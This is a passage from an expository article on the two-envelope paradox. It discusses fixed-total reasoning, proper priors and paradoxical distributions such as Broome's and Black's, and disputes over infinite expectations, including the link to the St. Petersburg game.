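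| Quantity the player holds constant | Procedure for which this is correct | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller amount, n | A coin toss decides which envelope gets n, and the other gets 2n | No preference |
| The amount in the player's envelope, x | The player's envelope gets x, and a coin toss decides whether the other gets 2x or x/2 | Switch |
| The amount in the other envelope, y | The other envelope gets y, and a coin toss decides whether the player's gets 2y or y/2 | Keep |

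Priest and Restall suggest checking this with repeated trials. Under the procedure in the middle row, a player who always switches wins 5/4 as much in the long run as one who always keeps. On their view, the switching argument produces a paradox only when somebody applies it to the procedure in the top row. A player who doesn't know the procedure has no reason to favour one description over another, and so should be indifferent.

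Hoffmann objects that there is no reason to stop at three procedures. He adds one equivalent to Sobel's version, in which each envelope is worth 9/8 of the first amount on average and the player should have no preference. There may be infinitely many more, and if the list had more procedures that favour switching than keeping, Priest and Restall's player would switch. Their conclusion may be right, but it should not depend on which procedures are listed.

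A better reply is that the random pick between two filled envelopes already rules out the two procedures that favour one envelope, because both require the person filling the envelopes to know which one is the player's. Hoffmann himself includes random selection among the conditions that define the problem.

If the expectations are finite, the fixed-total calculation requires only that the player pick at random. A random pick ensures that the average total is the same whether the player gets the smaller amount or the larger, however the envelopes were filled. This holds even if no procedure set the amounts. In another of Hoffmann's examples, two uncles each send John money for his birthday, and one sum happens to be twice the other. If John picks one of the envelopes at random, he has no reason to swap it.

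## What a prior settles, and what infinite expectations reopen

Holding the total constant corrects the amounts in the switching argument. The other suspect step is the assumption that the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half, which was right only at £20 in the worked example. A proper prior can make this assumption right at many amounts, but not at every amount.

### Why the odds cannot be even at every amount

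Suppose every amount is a power of 2 (£1, £2, £4 and so on), and let q(n) be the probability that the smaller sum is £2ⁿ. A player who finds £4 has either the smaller sum from the pair £4 and £8 or the larger sum from the pair £2 and £4. The player is equally likely to pick either envelope in a pair, so the odds that the other envelope holds double rather than half are q(2) to q(1). For a player who finds £2ⁿ, the odds are q(n) to q(n−1).

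Even odds at every amount therefore require q(0), q(1), q(2) and so on to be equal. Equal values add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive, but never to 1, so no proper prior gives even odds at every amount. An upper limit does not help, because a player who finds the highest amount is certain to lose by switching.

Gill proves the same result for amounts of any kind. If the averages are finite, the result follows from the link already noted between the amount in an envelope and whether it is the larger one. If the averages are infinite, Gill replaces each amount with a score that rises with the amount but never passes a fixed limit. The scores have finite averages and keep the envelopes in the same order, so the proof still works.

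A case with four equally likely smaller sums, £1, £2, £4 and £8, shows how much a single exception can matter.

| Amount in hand | Probability | Average in the other envelope | Expected gain | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1/8 | £2 | +£1 | +£0.125 |
| £2 | 1/4 | £2.50 | +£0.50 | +£0.125 |
| £4 | 1/4 | £5 | +£1 | +£0.25 |
| £8 | 1/4 | £10 | +£2 | +£0.50 |
| £16 | 1/8 | £8 | −£8 | −£1 |

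Switching gains money on average at every amount except £16. The average gain at £2, £4 and £8 is exactly 25 per cent, the figure used in the switching argument, but the loss at £16 cancels all the gains.

Gill thinks it is too easy to dismiss even odds just because no proper prior produces them. A player with no idea how much money is involved might want to assume them, and a proper prior can come as close to them as one likes. If the smaller sum is equally likely to be any of 100 amounts, doubling from £1 to £2⁹⁹, the odds are even 99 per cent of the time. But the average smaller sum is then more than £10²⁸, and there is an 87 per cent chance that the actual one is less than a hundredth of that. Gill concludes that such a player's mistake is to let the expected value guide the decision.

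### A proper prior that still favours switching

Switching can look attractive even when doubling and halving are not equally likely. Doubling £2ⁿ gains twice as much as halving it loses, so switching has a positive expected gain whenever q(n) is more than half of q(n−1). The probabilities can shrink slowly enough to meet this condition and still add up to 1.

One of Broome's distributions does this with q(n) = (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, which gives probabilities of 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. Someone could produce it by tossing a coin that lands tails two times in three. They start with £1, double it for every tail before the first head, and put the result in one envelope and twice as much in the other.

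If a player finds £4, the envelopes contain either £4 and £8, a pair with probability 4/27, or £2 and £4, a pair with probability 6/27. The other envelope then holds £8 with probability 2/5 and £2 with probability 3/5, an average of £4.40. The same odds apply at every amount from £2 up, so the other envelope holds on average 1.1 times the amount found. If the player finds £1, the other envelope must hold £2.

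This is a paradoxical distribution, meaning a proper prior under which, given any amount the player might find, the expected value of the other envelope is higher than that amount. The switching argument's probabilities of 1/2 are wrong here, since a player who finds £2 or more will probably lose by switching. But correcting them only reduces the expected gain from 25 per cent to 10 per cent.

*When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us* (Norton 1998) describes a family of such priors. Each probability is k times the one before, where k lies between 1/2 and 1, and at every amount above £1 the expected gain is (2k − 1)/(2k + 2) of the amount in hand. Broome's distribution has k = 2/3. If k is 0.9, the gain is about 21 per cent. As k approaches 1, the gain approaches the switching argument's figure of 25 per cent, but no proper prior in the family reaches it.

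### Why the expected value must be infinite

Every paradoxical distribution gives the envelopes an infinite expected value, as Gill shows in a short proof. Suppose that, whatever amount the chosen envelope contains, the other envelope's expected value is higher than that amount. If the overall expected values are finite, averaging over all the amounts makes the other envelope's higher. But the envelope was chosen at random, so the two must be equal. There is no contradiction if both are infinite, because averaging then gives infinity for each.

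With powers of 2, one can also see where the gains go. Add up the entries in the last column of the table, starting from £1. The running totals are £0.125, £0.25, £0.50 and £1, and the loss at £16 then brings the total to zero. For any prior of this kind without a highest amount, the running total up to £2ᵏ is

G(k) = 1/2 × 2ᵏ × q(k).

The formula is so simple because each new amount brings a loss that cancels the previous running total and a gain that replaces it.

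The expected value of the smaller sum is q(0) + 2q(1) + 4q(2) + 8q(3) + ..., and G(k) is half the term 2ᵏq(k). If the series has a finite total, its terms shrink towards zero, so G(k) does too, and the average gain from switching is zero. But if the expected gain from switching is positive at every amount, G(k) increases with k, so the terms cannot shrink to zero and the expected value of the smaller sum is infinite. On Broome's distribution, G(k) is (1/6)(4/3)ᵏ, which grows without limit.

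An unlimited range of amounts is not enough to cause the problem. Clark and Shackel give an example in which q(0) is 1/2 and every later q(n) is (1/3)ⁿ. There is no highest amount, but each envelope has an expected value of £3.75. On average, switching pays only at £1 and £2, which contribute gains of £1/4 and £1/12. It loses at every higher amount, and these infinitely many losses add up to £1/3, cancelling the gains.

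### Players who do not know the prior

Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma object that the player has no prior to work with. Hoffmann quotes them as saying that the Bayesian solutions are "not applicable because they depend on the unknown function f", where f is the distribution of the amounts. Priest and Restall argue similarly that infinitely many distributions fit what the player knows. If the player finds $10, some of these distributions make it certain that the other envelope holds $5, and others that it holds $20.

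*Distributional inference*, a thesis on statistical inference, treats the puzzle as one of many cases where information is useful only to someone who knows how it came about. Another case is a report that a die has landed on an even number. The chance of a six is then not necessarily one third, because if the informant always announces a six as "six", the report "even" rules out a six.

Bayesians reply that the prior expresses the player's own degrees of belief, so the player doesn't need to discover it. Hoffmann answers that if any degrees of belief will do, there is little point in asking which choice is rational. But the results above hold for every proper prior. The odds are uneven for at least some amounts, and if the expected value is finite, switching without looking gains nothing on average. In the closed version with finite expectations, the player therefore doesn't need to know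 which prior is correct.

The objection is much stronger in the opened version, where the advice to a player who finds $10 does depend on the prior. Even there, a player without a prior can use a strategy from Cover (1987). Gill recounts it for a related guessing game, but it also works for envelopes. Before looking, the player picks a random number by a method that gives every interval of positive numbers some chance of containing it. The player then switches only if the amount found is below that number.

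Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. If the random number falls between them, the player switches from $10 and keeps $20, ending up with $20 either way. If it falls outside that range, the player makes the same choice whichever amount they see, and gets $15 on average. The strategy therefore does better than never looking, whatever the pair of amounts, although the player cannot know by how much. The proof holds the pair constant, as the fixed-total calculation does.

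### Three averages from one distribution

On Broome's distribution, the average gain is infinite, and some writers reject infinite averages as absurd. To avoid this objection, Clark and Shackel use a distribution from Robert Black whose average gain appears to be finite. Its probabilities start with q(0) = 1/6, and each later q(n) is half the previous one plus (1/4)ⁿ. The first three are 1/6, 1/3 and 11/48, and the whole series sums to 1. Each probability is more than half the one before, so the expected gain from switching is positive at every amount, and the expected value of each envelope is again infinite.

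The gain from switching £1 for £2, multiplied by its probability, is 1/12 of a pound, and so is the loss from switching £2 for £1. For the next three pairs, the figures are 1/3, 11/24 and 25/48, rising towards 7/12. One can find the average gain by working out the gain for each value of some quantity and then averaging the results. This is called conditioning on the quantity, and the answer depends on which quantity one chooses.

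| Conditioning on | Sum of the weighted gains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The amount in hand | 1/12 + (1/3 − 1/12) + (11/24 − 1/3) + ... | 7/12 |
| The total | (1/12 − 1/12) + (1/3 − 1/3) + (11/24 − 11/24) + ... | 0 |
| The amount in the other envelope | −1/12 + (1/12 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 11/24) + ... | −7/12 |

All three sums contain the same gains and losses, grouped differently. Clark and Shackel argue that only conditioning on the total is correct. Wherever one stops adding in the row that conditions on the total, every gain has been included with its equally likely matching loss. In the top row, the latest gain always lacks its matching loss, and in the bottom row, the latest loss lacks its matching gain. The two envelopes differ only in their labels, so a rational player could not trust the top row over the bottom one.

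This comes close to extending the fixed-total calculation to infinite expectations, although Clark and Shackel do not cite the 1997 paper. They also describe a contrasting case in which someone fills the player's envelope first, then puts half or double that amount in the other, with odds chosen to fit Black's distribution. They say the player should swap in that case, for an average gain of 7/12.

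The contrast is less convincing than McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's coin toss. With Clark and Shackel's odds, "£2 here and £4 there" has the same probability as "£4 here and £2 there", and the same is true of every other pair. These are the probabilities of the original game, so it is hard to see why the player should now choose differently. In the 1997 case the coin is fair, so no proper prior for the first amount can make every pair equally likely both ways round, and the order of events therefore changes the probabilities.

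### Is there an expected gain at all?

Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, reply that standard decision theory gives none of the three answers. An infinite sum counts as an expected value only if it converges absolutely, meaning its total would still be finite if every loss were counted as a gain. Otherwise, rearranging the terms could produce any total. The sum of gains and losses here does not converge absolutely, so the theory does not rank switching against keeping.

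Meacham and Weisberg also think the argument for conditioning on the total begs the question. Everyone agrees that each gain has a matching loss somewhere in the infinite sum, but it doesn't follow that the two must be grouped together, and someone who favoured the top row would not accept that they must. If symmetry is a good enough reason to group them, it is also a good enough reason to be indifferent between the envelopes without the calculation.

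In *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, Clark and Shackel answer that ordinary convergence is enough and that conditioning is a standard way to calculate expectations. They compare the puzzle with Newcomb's problem, in which an act can be good evidence of a reward without causing it. Many philosophers respond by basing decision theory on what acts cause, and Clark and Shackel similarly want the choice of which quantity to condition on to depend on how the envelopes were prepared.

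Meacham and Weisberg are right about the definition. The possible pairs have no natural order, so a total that changes with the order is not a property of the player's choice. Ackermans uses a standard definition that needs no ordering and subtracts the sum of the losses from the sum of the gains. Here both sums are infinite, so their difference is undefined. Ackermans also proves that if the expected gain from switching exists, it must be zero. Exchanging the envelopes' labels turns every gain into an equally likely loss, so the expected gain would have to equal its own negative.

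According to Ackermans, the 7/12 is the average of the gains the player would expect after looking inside. That is a genuine expectation, but of a different quantity. The mistake is in the decision rule that goes from "I would expect to gain by switching, whatever I found" to "I should switch now". This inference from an unknown made the opened and closed versions seem equivalent.

Clark and Shackel and their critics also disagree about the opened version. Clark and Shackel hold that a player who finds more than £1 should still be indifferent, because always switching does no better over many games. Meacham and Weisberg reply that a player who finds £4 should switch, because there are only two possibilities and the average gain across them is finite and positive. Norton's frequencies support them. On Broome's distribution, a player who switched only when the envelope held £16 would gain an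 average of £1.60 per switch in the long run. But Clark and Shackel are right that always switching brings no advantage, since it doesn't change the chance of ending up with each amount. It is odd that a player can follow good advice in every case and be no better off, and appealing to undefined expectations does not make this less odd.

### The St. Petersburg game

Broome had already connected these cases with the St. Petersburg game. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected payment is

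1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which is infinite. The prize is usually small, though, and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, Chalmers (2002) fills each of two envelopes with the winnings from a separate round of the St. Petersburg game. Whatever amount the player finds in one envelope, the other still has an infinite expected value, so the player should want to switch. Before the player looks, however, the envelopes are exactly alike. The same conflict appears even though neither amount is set at double the other and nobody has confused one total with another. Chalmers concludes that when expectations are infinite, we cannot infer that switching is better without looking from the fact that it is better at every amount the player might find. In 1994 he had called the infinite case merely counterintuitive, because any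 finite sum disappoints a player who expected infinity. He later decided that this explanation accounted for the expected values but didn't resolve whether the player should switch.

The invalid principle resembles a sound one, that the player should switch without looking if switching would bring more money in every possible outcome. In the envelope cases, switching brings more only on average for each amount the player might find, and for every amount above the minimum it may bring less.

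Clark and Shackel reject the comparison. They say the St. Petersburg puzzle is about why people will not pay a large finite price for an infinite expectation, whereas the two-envelope paradox is about a calculation that makes a pointless swap look profitable. They also propose a version in which the player keeps neither envelope. A player who swaps receives the gain or pays the loss, and one who does not swap gets nothing. The infinite value of the envelopes then seems irrelevant.

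Even when the prizes don't come from a St. Petersburg game, the paradox still relies on infinite expected values like that game's. Norton proves that in any symmetrical choice of this kind with no negative payoffs, the expected gain can depend on how the outcomes are grouped only if both options have infinite expected values. Clark and Shackel's version simply subtracts the amount in one envelope from the amount in the other. The two puzzles still differ in an important way, since the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, while the gain from swapping envelopes has no expected value at all.

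### What becomes of the fixed-total calculation

On Broome's and Black's distributions, the fixed-total calculation still correctly gives an expected gain of zero from switching for each possible total. The difficulty is in inferring that the expected gain is also zero overall. The argument for switching makes the same kind of inference, from a positive expected gain for every amount in hand to a positive expected gain overall. A player who rejects that inference as a reason to switch cannot then use it as a reason to be indifferent. Norton therefore counts the zero, like the positive and negative answers, as an illusion of grouping.

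Repeated games do not justify assigning swapping a value of zero either. Norton shows that, for the family of priors that includes Broome's, the average gain from always swapping does not converge. For any range around zero, however wide, the average is more likely than not to lie outside it after enough games, because a single enormous gain or loss outweighs all the earlier results.

When the expected values are infinite, symmetry can still justify indifference. Swapping unopened envelopes leaves the player with the same probability of receiving each amount, so anyone who cares only about those probabilities has no reason to swap. This argument doesn't use expected values, so it applies whether they are finite or infinite.
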